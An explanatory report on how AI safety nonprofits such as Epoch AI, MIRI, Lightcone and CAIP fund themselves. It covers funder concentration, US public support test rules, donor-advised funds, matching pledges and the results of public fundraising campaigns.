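# How AI safety nonprofits diversify their income, and what each source costs them

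## Who pays for AI safety nonprofits now, and what would count as diversification?

AI safety nonprofits are charities that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as people using a model to build a weapon or losing control of AI systems. Most depend on grants from a few very rich donors. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), probably supplies about half of the philanthropic money in the field, and for years it supplied more. Revenue diversification means drawing income from several sources, so that a nonprofit can continue its work if it loses one.

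AI safety nonprofits do different kinds of work, which affects whom they can ask for money. A training organization can charge for a course, for example, while a group that drafts proposals for international agreements has no obvious customer. Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research on making AI models safe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what models can do, and Epoch AI collects data on where the technology is heading. BlueDot Impact runs courses, and MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The Institute for Law & AI and other policy groups work on what governments could require of AI companies. Other organizations provide the rest with offices, events, websites and systems for handing out grants.

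US tax law divides charities, or 501(c)(3) organizations, into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation typically gets its money from one or a few sources and faces stricter rules. The public support test helps determine which type a charity is. A restricted grant pays for a named purpose. An unrestricted grant, often labelled "general support", can pay for anything within the recipient's mission, including rent and accountants. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity that a donor pays into and later recommends how to distribute. Earned income is payment for goods or services, such as course fees or a contract to test a model.

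### The funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform that itself moves money to AI safety projects, keeps a running tally of the larger funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These are its figures as of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
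| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | UK nonprofit pooling money from over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
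| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | New joint grant round for several funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training organization that now also makes grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers |
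| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open platform for funding projects |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

The rows add up to about $566M for 2025 and $1.85B for 2026. Coefficient's share of those totals falls from 72% to 54%, even though its giving more than doubles.

The fall is uncertain because Manifund's compilers call many of the numbers best guesses, and some of those guesses have changed a lot. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview at about $350M for 2026 by doubling half a year's growth in a counter on Longview's website, from $89M to $266M. The November figure of $200M comes from Longview's hiring materials, which have since been taken down. The $250M for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate. It starts from the $130M or more in AI resilience grants that the Foundation said in June it was finalizing, but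 by November the Foundation had still not published a list of them. If the Foundation is excluded, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%.

Coefficient Giving's figure for 2026 could cover AI alone or AI and biosecurity together. In September, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025 and over $1B for 2026. On a recruitment page, however, Coefficient expects around $1B for AI and biosecurity together. Biosecurity had already received more than $150M by September, so if the $1B covers both, AI gets perhaps $850M and the share drops to half.

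Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6M, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz's money is in two rows. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that his and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the $7B that Coefficient has given away, and he is also paying for $29M of SFF's main 2026 round. Other money is missing. Coefficient's public grants database does not include its largest AI safety grant, $160M to a new research organization called Resolution, and Manifund's table has no rows for governments. The figures are rough, but one funder clearly gives at least nearly as much as all the others in the table combined.

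AI safety has many donors. Manifund's larger database, Trace, listed more than 800 funders on the same date, though it covers grants back to 2007 and, as *Announcing Trace* explains, fills gaps with rough estimates. Few donors are large, and few of the large ones are new. According to the earlier bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

### Measuring concentration

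The simplest measure, used above, is the share of income that comes from the largest donor. It doesn't reflect how the rest of the income is divided, so an organization with two donors at 50% each gets the same score as one with a donor at 50% and fifty donors at 1% each.

Economists handle this with the sum of squared shares, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Write each donor's share of income as a fraction, s₁, s₂ and so on, square each one and add:

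H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 with a single donor and 1/n with n equal donors, so 1/H can be read as a number of equal donors. If three donors provide a half, a quarter and a quarter of an organization's income, H is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, which is as concentrated as having about 2.7 equal donors. For the funders in the table, H falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to a rise from 1.8 equal funders to 3.0. The calculation treats funders as unrelated, so it understates concentration where their wealth comes from the same AI companies.

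Coefficient's share of the field's funding limits how far nonprofits can diversify as a group. If all their money came from the funders in the table, and Coefficient supplied 54% of it, then Coefficient's average share of their budgets, weighted by budget size, would also be 54%. One organization could be well below that only if others were above it. For all of them to diversify at once, new money would have to come from outside, or Coefficient would have to give less.

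### Epoch AI's donor list

Few organizations publish enough for an outsider to do this calculation, but Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine donors since 2022, with dates for all of them and amounts for all but one.

Coefficient accounts for $47.8M, or 96%, of the $50.1M in donations to Epoch with stated amounts. The remaining $2.2M comes from seven donors, the largest of which are SFF ($646,000) and Jaan Tallinn personally ($600,000, through a donor-advised fund). H is 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 equal donors, compared with 1 if Coefficient were the only donor.

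The largest entry is a $22.7M grant from October 2026. It is probably the first instalment of the $68M over three years that Coefficient Giving announced for Epoch in September, since it is almost exactly a third of that amount. Coefficient's share of the listed funding rose from 86% in 2025 to 98% in the first ten months of 2026. Concentration fell across the field in those two years but rose at Epoch, because its main donor increased its giving faster than other donors were willing to. The same may be happening at Redwood Research, for which Coefficient has recommended more than $70M over two years.

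The 96% figure somewhat overstates Epoch's dependence on Coefficient. Epoch lists only donations of $70,000 or more, gives no amount for a Schmidt Sciences grant, and names its contract clients, including several AI developers, without saying what they paid. But the missing income would have to exceed $45M to bring Coefficient's share below half, and Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

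Diversification also depends on how freely the money can be spent. Only $3.4M of Coefficient's contribution is for specific purposes (a data center tracker, a compute budget, and improvements to a mathematics benchmark). The other $44.4M is general support, which Epoch can spend on projects of its choice. Several of the smaller gifts each fund one project, such as $100,000 for robotics research or $200,000 for a pilot benchmark. Grants like these add donors but would do little to cover salaries if the main donor left.

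Most organizations publish much vaguer information. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and calls them "a diverse group", but gives no amounts. H would be 0.2 if the five gave equally and above 0.8 if one of them gave 90%. *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025), published by Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), shows one grant of $6.65M over two years, about a fifth of the $30M, awarded in April 2025 on Coefficient's recommendation. Another of the five supporters, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has also received money from Coefficient.

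### Three things a new source can do

FAR.AI hopes that having several funders will help it survive changes in the funding environment, keep its research independent and expand. These are the three usual aims of diversification, and each requires different donors, though people tend to mention them together.

The first concern is survival, because funders sometimes leave. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6M a year through 2024, recorded only $1.2M in 2025 and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20M a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund, that seems not to have materialized. Whether a nonprofit survives the loss of a funder depends on how much of its budget would remain without its largest donor, and how many months its reserves could cover the rest. A long commitment from a single donor also helps until it runs out. Epoch's funding, for example, is more concentrated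 in 2026 than it was in 2025, but Epoch is probably safer until 2029.

Freedom to disagree with a donor is harder to measure, because the evidence would be reports that nonprofits chose not to write, but occasionally a case becomes public. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation from a researcher over public statements that it said were contrary to its values, and its funders declined to pay the rest of the grant. The case shows that a second funder can also withdraw support over what a grantee says. In policy work, a donor's identity also affects how others receive the work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. It adds that some conservative groups may not be a good fit for Good Ventures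 at all, so they would need another funder to exist.

The last aim is more money. Coefficient says it can usually point outside donors to opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Coefficient is recruiting donors and gives no calculation for this claim, but part of the reasoning is easy to follow. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. If an organization caps its largest donor at a share c of its income, and everyone else gives X, the largest donor can give at most cX/(1 − c). Each outside dollar therefore lets the large donor give another dollar if the cap is one half, or another 50 cents if it is one third.

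By the same formula, if Epoch had capped Coefficient's share at half of its listed donations, the $2.2M from others would have allowed only $2.2M from Coefficient, for a total of $4.4M instead of $50.1M. Epoch would have been freer and better protected against a donor's exit but much smaller, and probably few directors would choose that.

The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five supporters, drew its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It gives a research group more money from a separate source, but it is a liability for a group whose job is to criticize those four companies. It also appears to be winding down, so it does little to help a grantee survive. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political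 parties active in AI policy. This policy gives it credibility but limits what it can raise. Smith cites an estimate of $370B in new philanthropic assets, mainly from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Astralis has ruled out a good part of it.

The main routes away from a single large donor are these:

- public fundraisers, sometimes with a matching pledge, in which a large donor adds money in proportion to what others give;
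- regranting and crowdfunding platforms such as Manifund, which moved about $7M in the first ten months of 2026;
- government grants and contracts, including pooled funds such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, worth over £27M;
- fiscal sponsors and universities, which receive and administer money for projects without charitable status of their own, usually for a fee;
- earned income from courses, venues and consulting;
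- contracts with AI developers;
- starting or becoming a company, as Theorem did when it went from research nonprofit to venture-backed startup.

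## Why does US tax law push a charity to find many donors?

Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify because of what they do. Most AI safety research and policy groups have to qualify by where their money comes from, and a group with one or two private donors can fail. The purpose, according to the Treasury regulation *§ 1.509(a)-3 Broadly, publicly supported organizations*, is to ensure that public charities are responsive to the general public rather than to the private interests of a few donors.

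A charity can qualify through either of two public support tests. The donations test (sections 509(a)(1) and 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code) suits organizations that rely on gifts and grants, while the fees test (section 509(a)(2)) suits those with many paying customers. Each year the charity reports its result to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Schedule A.

### The donations test

The charity first adds up its total support, the denominator of the fraction, for the current tax year and the four before it. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026), total support includes gifts, grants, investment income and net income from unrelated business, but not fees for work that furthers the charity's mission.

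Next, the charity works out the numerator, which is how much of that money counts as public support. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count only up to 2% of total support over the five years. Spouses, some other relatives and companies under a donor's control share one 2% allowance. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are married, would count as one donor, while two colleagues who hold shares in the same AI company would count as two.

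Government grants and grants from most other public charities have no such cap. *Publicly Supported Organizations*, a 1980 IRS training text, explains that a publicly supported charity's grants are indirect gifts from the public because the charity got its money from the public. The same text notes that support from foreign governments can count as public support, so a US group with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute could presumably count the full amount. But if an agency is mainly buying a service for its own direct needs, the payment is a fee and is excluded from the donations test.

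A charity passes the public support test if its public support is at least a third of its total support. A charity with only private donors needs at least 17 of them, because each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, and 16 donors would reach only 32%. The test result covers the tax year tested and the next one. A new charity doesn't have to pass until its sixth year, although the IRS advises it to do the calculation privately before then.

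Large multi-year grants make the percentage change sharply. A charity that uses accrual accounting records the present value of the whole grant when it receives the commitment, even if the money arrives over three years. The full amount stays in the five-year calculation until the year in which the charity recorded it drops out.

### A worked example

Suppose a charity receives $10M over five years, so the 2% cap is $200,000. One private foundation gives $7M, one individual gives $1M, small donors give $1.5M in total, and a government gives $0.5M.

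| Source | Amount given | Public support | Public support if the $7M comes from a public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $7M | $0.2M | $7M |
| One individual | $1M | $0.2M | $0.2M |
| Small donors | $1.5M | $1.5M | $1.5M |
| Government | $0.5M | $0.5M | $0.5M |
| Total | $10M | $2.4M (24%) | $9.2M (92%) |

With a private foundation as its largest donor, the charity is well short of a third. It could make up the difference with small gifts. Each extra dollar adds $1.04 to public support, because the dollar itself counts and the cap for each of the two large donors rises by two cents. If x is the extra amount in millions, the charity needs

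2.4 + 1.04x = (10 + x)/3

which gives x = 1.32. So it has to raise about $1.32M more, nearly doubling what it gets from small donors. The same $1.32M from one new foundation would leave it slightly worse off, at 23.7%, since most of the money would go into the denominator only.

The charity can also fall back on the 10% facts-and-circumstances test. To pass, it must have public support of at least 10%, make a continuous, genuine effort to raise money from the public, governments or other charities, and show that it is public in character. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives the example of a charity with 15% public support, which has to explain on Schedule A why it still qualifies.

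A charity relying on the fallback has a stronger case if its board represents broad public interests, and so does one that regularly publishes research that universities or the public use widely. Many AI safety research groups could make the second argument. A board made up of the main donor's associates would weaken the case, and the further the charity falls below the one-third threshold, the more it has to prove by other means. The fallback is less certain than the threshold, which only requires arithmetic.

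A charity can also leave an unusual grant out of both the numerator and the denominator. The grant must be unexpectedly large and big enough to endanger the charity's status. It must also come from a disinterested donor who was attracted by the charity's public support. If the $7M grant qualified, total support would fall to $3M and the cap to $60,000. Public support would then be about 69%, assuming none of the small donors gave more than $60,000.

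Regular grants from a main funder are unlikely to qualify as "unusual grants". Under *§ 1.509(a)-3 Broadly, publicly supported organizations*, the IRS looks less favorably on gifts from founders and from people who have already provided a substantial part of the charity's support. Repeatedly using unusual grants for running costs also counts against the charity.

The exclusion is more useful when a charity suddenly loses funding. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202623021* (2026) concerns a charity that had lost federal funding and asked about a one-time grant from a donor that had previously given modest amounts. The IRS apparently approved the request. An AI safety nonprofit that lost its main funder might be able to use the same exclusion for a rescue grant.

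### The legal form of the payer

If a public charity gives the $7M, as in the last column of the table, the recipient's public support rises from 24% to 92%. The recipient still has the same number of donors and would be in just as much trouble if the largest one left. The test depends on the donor's legal form, so a high percentage is weak evidence of independence.

Donors can use this rule through a donor-advised fund because the public charity that runs the fund, known as the sponsor, legally owns the money. Leff (2026) explains in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right* that the sponsor almost always follows the donor's advice. According to *IRS Provides Some Limited Guidance on Donor Advised Funds*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, a charity with a single donor is a private foundation if the donor pays it directly, but a public charity if the donor's fund pays.

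The 2% cap still applies to a donor who gives money to a public charity on the understanding, even an unstated one, that it will go to a particular recipient. In practice, donors can choose the recipient through a donor-advised fund without triggering the cap, because their advice doesn't bind the fund's sponsor. A grant through any other public charity needs more care if the original donor picked the recipient.

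The IRS has considered closing this route, and its *Comments Requested on Donor Advised Fund Issues* (2017) set out possible new rules for public comment. According to JD Supra's *Donor-Advised Funds*, charities would have to treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the donor behind it, and treat all anonymous gifts as coming from one person.

This change does not seem to have taken effect. Leff still calls the route an "egregious remaining loophole" and argues that new regulations or legislation should close it. The Treasury proposed other rules for donor-advised funds in November 2023, but the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still listed them as proposed in May 2026.

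The loophole matters for AI safety because Coefficient Giving pays through several legal entities. Its *Our Structure* lists a public charity (Coefficient Giving Advisors), donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the donor-advised funds are at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust.

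A grant from one of those donor-advised funds counts in full as public support, while a grant from Good Ventures, a private foundation, counts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The cap should also apply to grants from the Action Fund, which is not a charity, because the IRS applies it to other non-charities such as business leagues. Grants from Coefficient Giving Advisors should count in full if that organization is publicly supported and nobody has earmarked the money. But most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, whichever entity makes the grant.

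Epoch AI's donor list illustrates how much it can matter which entity pays a grant. Coefficient accounts for 96% of the amounts stated there. If a private foundation had paid all of that share, a charity with exactly those donations would have public support of between 6% and 7%, too low even for the fallback. If donor-advised funds had paid it, public support would be close to 100%. Epoch's actual percentage will differ because the list is incomplete. A grantee close to the threshold should ask Coefficient which entity will pay before it starts looking for hundreds of small donors.

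The test can also give odd results when all the donors are private and give directly. If one donor provides 68% of a charity's support and sixteen others provide 2% each, public support is 34% and the charity passes, even though its income is as concentrated as if it came from 2.1 equal donors. A charity funded by ten unrelated foundations giving 10% each would be much safer if one left, but its public support is only 20%, so it has to rely on the fallback.

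### The test for charities with paying customers

The fees test helps organizations that earn money from their mission, for example by selling places on a course. To pass, a charity must get more than a third of its support from gifts, grants, membership fees and payments for mission-related services, and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business.

Each year, service fees from any one payer count only up to $5,000 or 1% of the charity's support for that year, whichever is greater. In an example from the Treasury's regulation, an organization with $100,000 in support provides services to two government bureaus for $25,000 each, and only $5,000 from each bureau counts.

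Large donors help a charity even less under this test than under the donations test. As Public Counsel's *Public Support Test* explains, gifts from a "substantial contributor" don't count at all. A private donor becomes one once their gifts total at least $5,000 and make up more than 2% of all the contributions the charity has ever received, and generally remains one afterwards. This test also has no 10% fallback.

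The fees test can work well for a training organization. Suppose 2,000 students pay $500 each in a year and a private foundation gives $1M. All the students' fees count as public support, so public support is 50% of the total. The donations test excludes the fees and counts only 2% of the foundation's grant. If that pattern continues for five years, the organization is a public charity only because it has paying students.

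An evaluator with the same grant and a few large contracts is in a much worse position. Suppose a private foundation gives it $1M and four AI developers each pay it $1M to test their models, which counts as part of its mission. Under the fees test, each contract counts for $50,000 and the grant doesn't count, so public support is $200,000 out of $5M, or 4%. Under the donations test, public support is 2%. The evaluator fails both tests even though its income comes in equal shares from five payers.

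If the $1M in gifts came from small donors, the evaluator would still fail the fees test, at 24%, but it would have 100% public support under the donations test, which excludes contract income. However, a charity cannot pass the donations test if almost all its support is fees and it gets an insignificant amount from the public or governments. A group like this therefore needs broad public donations, a government grant or a grant from another public charity in addition to its contracts.

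### What a charity loses by failing

Failing the public support test for one year does not change a charity's status. If it fails for two tax years in a row and doesn't qualify as a public charity in another way, it becomes a private foundation for limited purposes from the start of the second year, including the tax on investment income. From the following year it is a private foundation for all purposes, though it remains tax-exempt.

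*Public Support for Not-For-Profits*, written by the accountant Gray in 2016, lists the main financial disadvantages of being a private foundation. A foundation then paid an excise tax of 1–2% on its net investment income, and its donors could deduct gifts worth up to 30% of their adjusted gross income, compared with 50% for gifts to a public charity. These figures are a decade old, so a charity would need to check the current ones.

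The tax is small for most AI safety nonprofits. An organization earning 4% on $10M in reserves would pay $8,000 a year at a 2% tax rate. Foundations also had to distribute at least 5% a year, but a nonprofit that spends most of its income on its own work would probably meet that requirement easily.

The effect on donors is probably more serious. Donors who give some kinds of property to a foundation can deduct only what they originally paid for it. Leff notes that this limit applies to illiquid property but not to publicly traded stock. An employee who gives away shares in an AI company before it goes public could therefore get a much smaller deduction by giving them to a foundation than to a public charity, because many employees paid very little for such shares.

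Other foundations also become more reluctant to give, because they face extra requirements when they fund organizations that are not public charities, such as monitoring how the recipient spends the money. A nonprofit that loses its public charity status because it relies on one foundation would therefore make extra work for that foundation and for any it approached as a replacement.

A foundation must also follow stricter rules on transactions with insiders and on spending to influence legislation. The legislation rules could be a serious problem for an AI policy group even if it kept its donors. But Gray points out that foundation status lets one family or organization have more control and removes the need to worry about public support.

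### An early appeal for small gifts

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once cited the public support test in a fundraising appeal. It told supporters that it was running short of public support and that small donations would let it accept more from its major donors. The appeal described the 2% cap and the 10% and one-third thresholds much as they are today, but used a four-year period, which was the rule until the IRS (2008) changed it to five years.

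The argument is correct for a charity whose major donors give directly. If a charity has one large private donor and many small ones, each dollar from the small donors lets it accept about $2.19 from the large one and still meet the one-third threshold, or $11.50 under the 10% fallback. A small gift can therefore be worth more to the charity than its face value, but only if the large donor wants to give more and the charity is close to the threshold.

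A public charity that gets too much support from big donors can keep the money and become a private foundation, so the appeal overstated the law when it said that the tax code prohibits such support. The charity can also ask the donor to give through a donor-advised fund, which is easier to arrange than a public fundraiser. For a nonprofit whose main donor already gives this way, the test is little reason to find more donors.

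A nonprofit in Britain or Switzerland without US tax-exempt status does not have to pass the test, so US tax law gives it no reason to look for more donors. Even in the US, universities qualify as public charities because they are schools, so a research center that is legally part of a university does not have to pass the test either.

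## How much can a public fundraiser raise?

In a public fundraiser, an organization openly asks individuals for money, usually with a target and a deadline. Two of the best-known AI safety nonprofits have each raised about $2M in a single campaign. That would pay a staff of ten for a year, but it covers only a few months at a larger organization. A little-known nonprofit would probably raise much less.

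### MIRI's December 2025 campaign

In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It had spent about two decades on technical research before switching to warning the public and governments about superintelligent AI, so it didn't know how many past donors would still support it. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10M in reserves and spend about $8M in 2026. It wanted reserves to cover two years, which left it $6M short. To close the gap, it asked donors for $4.4M, and SFF pledged up to $1.6M in matching money.

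According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. This was 41% of what MIRI had asked them for, but it earned all the matching funds, bringing the campaign's total to $3.4M. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to reach the target. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
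| About 350 donors | $1.8M | 11% |
| SFF match | $1.6M | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10M | 61% |
| Total | $16.3M | 100% |

By the concentration measure used earlier for Epoch's donors, this is equivalent to having 2.4 donors who each gave the same amount. The 350 people made MIRI's income more diverse, but their money would cover less than three months of spending at its 2026 rate. The campaign may have helped bring in the $2.9M, since that donor wanted to complete a public target. MIRI's account doesn't link the $10M to the campaign.

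The gifts from the public were also uneven. The average was about $5,150, but only about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 gave an average of $1,000, those 50 provided more than 80% of the $1.8M.

In summer 2015, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest fundraiser up to that point (Soares, 2015). The 2025 fundraiser raised almost three times as much, without adjusting for inflation, but from only a third more donors. MIRI counted all anonymous donors in 2025 as one person, so the real increase in donors was somewhat larger. It was still small, given how much public interest in AI had grown and that MIRI had just published a *New York Times* bestseller.

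MIRI's average gift can be used to estimate roughly how many donors other appeals would need. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a small research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, asked for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep 12 months of reserves, which would take about 78 gifts of MIRI's average size. Forethought, which studies how society could handle a rapid transition to advanced AI, asked for $3.9M in 2025. That would take more than 750 donors, over twice as many as MIRI had, so an appeal on that scale probably depends on a few people or foundations giving most of the money.

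### Lightcone's yearly appeals

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion about AI safety, and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Lightcone relies heavily on individual donors because few large foundations are able or willing to fund it.

In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $3M for the next 12 months. It had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to close or make very deep cuts if it raised less than $2M. When the appeal ended in January 2025, it had raised over $2.1M and expected another $100,000–200,000.

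Lightcone's public appeal was fairly successful, but it still needed institutional funders to get through the year. It lacked the money for one of two $1M interest payments on Lighthaven's mortgage and considered borrowing against a neighboring property. Mid-year grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund let it pay without the loan.

At the time of its 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month of spending in the bank. It needed about $2M to continue as before and hoped for $3M. If it raised less than $1.4M, it expected to close and sell Lighthaven unless donors firmly promised more. In June 2026, Lightcone's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155, just above that threshold. Lightcone also takes gifts by other routes, so the true total may be higher.

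The two appeals had similar results, but neither gave Lightcone much of a reserve. An organization in this position has to persuade its donors again every year. MIRI could accept a disappointing result more easily because it already had more than a year's spending in the bank.

### An appeal that failed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days. CAIP had a ten-person team, $150,000 in cash, and expenses of at least $133,000 a month, or $1.6M a year.

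CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe lists eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and MIRI. He still hoped for money from five other sources, but SFF, for example, would probably not pay until September or October. CAIP needed more than $530,000 to last until the end of September, or over 100 times the average gift to MIRI.

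The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had also tried crowdfunding on Manifund. An early request for general support raised nothing. A later one, for its advocacy in 2025, was still $20,000 short of its minimum with 11 days left, according to a CAIP update. A third, *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk* (2025), was meant to keep the organization going through September. CAIP did not find enough money to continue and closed.

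CAIP had several handicaps that MIRI and Lightcone did not. It was a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, so donors could not deduct their gifts from their taxes. It had spent its two years getting to know congressional staff, and its newsletter had only a little over 2,000 subscribers. If one in ten subscribers had given $1,000, CAIP would have had enough money to operate for another six weeks.

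Green-Lowe also saw no sensible way to shrink CAIP. He argued that two lobbyists were already few for 535 members of Congress, and that they needed policy experts and organizers behind them. Lightcone's donors could see what it would do with $1.4M, $2M or more, whereas CAIP's donors had to consider the risk that it would close anyway and waste their gift.

The rejections probably made the appeal harder too. Green-Lowe says none of the funders shared specific criticisms of CAIP's work, though some had heard from others that it was not a good use of money. A small donor has little chance of checking a lobbying group's work and may assume that the large funders had good reason to say no.

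Some advice to small donors relies on large funders' judgment in this way. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, prompted partly by CAIP's closure, repeats a description of another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, as "likely the safest bet" because Open Philanthropy had given it large grants. It adds that the group needs money less because of those grants. Donors who choose the safe bet give to groups the main funder already supports, so they do little to help a nonprofit that this funder has turned down.

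### Does a match add money?

A matching pledge has a rate and a limit. SFF offered MIRI a dollar for every dollar from donors, up to $1.6M. It offered Lightcone 12.5 cents per dollar on the first $2.6M, so at most $325,000. Until the limit was reached, a $1,000 gift would bring in $2,000 for MIRI or $1,125 for Lightcone.

Lightcone had applied for a matching rate of 25%. Jaan Tallinn had earlier helped it pay a settlement to the estate of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, and treated part of the money as an advance on future grants. He plans to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone and deduct the other half from the advance, until these deductions total $1.29M. A full match would therefore bring Lightcone $325,000 in cash and reduce the advance by the same amount. If SFF keeps recommending grants to Lightcone, a donated dollar is arguably worth $1.25, though some of the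 benefit comes later.

All of these figures assume that the charity would have received none of the matching money without the match. Suppose it would have received a fraction p of it anyway. A match at rate m then adds only

m(1 − p)

for each donated dollar. A 1:1 match adds 50 cents if p is one half and 10 cents if p is 0.9. In the second case it does less than a 12.5% match whose money depends entirely on the donors. The advertised rate is therefore a poor guide unless donors also know what the funder would do with the money if the campaign failed.

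MIRI's match probably brought it extra money. MIRI told donors that it would receive SFF's grant only if their gifts matched it. By MIRI's final figures, donors had given about $1.22M before December 31. If they had stopped there, MIRI would also have lost $380,000 from SFF. Its first count in January came to just over $1.6M, barely enough for the full SFF grant.

The benefit to AI safety as a whole is harder to judge because SFF could have given any unclaimed matching money to other groups. If a donor thinks those groups would have done half as much good with it as MIRI, the 1:1 match is worth 50 cents per dollar donated, even though MIRI receives a full extra dollar. If the donor thinks they would have done as much good as MIRI, the match gives no extra reason to donate.

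MIRI's 2015 fundraiser gives a reason to be skeptical of matches. Soares explained that it had no match because the large donors who would normally have provided one gave directly to the fundraiser. Those donors were evidently willing to support MIRI without a match. If that was also true in earlier years, their matches may have encouraged other people to give but added little to what the large donors would have given anyway.

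The anonymous $2.9M gift may even have worked like a match in reverse. By MIRI's count, it was about $2.8M short of its target in January, almost exactly what the donor offered. If the donor wanted to fill the gap, another $500,000 from the public would have reduced the gift by about $500,000. Small donors could not have known this in December, and MIRI apparently didn't either, since it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

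### Renewal and independence

Of MIRI's 350 donors, 155 had given before. They provided 62% of the money, or about $7,200 each, compared with about $3,500 for each new donor. Their return is encouraging after six years without a campaign and a complete change of strategy. Calculating a renewal rate would also require the number of past donors who gave nothing this time.

Comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal suggest why some donors renew or stop. One person gave another $1,000 for the same reasons as the year before. A couple gave $100,000, about twice their previous gift, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. Another donor gave $100,000 in 2024 but decided against doing so again in 2025, partly because they were unenthusiastic about new projects such as the website Lightcone built for a report on reforming the Democratic Party.

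Losing that one donor was equivalent to losing almost 5% of what Lightcone raised in the 2024 campaign. Replacing that money would take 19 new donors giving MIRI's average amount. Lightcone's public support is therefore less stable than you might expect from its long list of donors, though much more stable than a single grant. Monthly donations would help, and at least two commenters had set them up, one of them for $50 a month.

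Small donors also make it easier to say unpopular things. The average donor provided 0.3% of what MIRI raised from the public, so hardly any of them could have changed its message by threatening to stop giving. The donor who disliked Lightcone's political work could not end it by withdrawing their support. A foundation that provides half the budget has much more influence, even if it never uses that influence.

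How much independence a public fundraiser gives a nonprofit depends on the share of the budget that small donors cover. MIRI's 350 donors could make up for the loss of a funder that provided $1M or $2M a year. If MIRI had come to rely on $10M from Moskovitz and he had then stopped giving because he objected to its message, they could not have replaced that money, and MIRI would have had to use its reserves or cut its spending.

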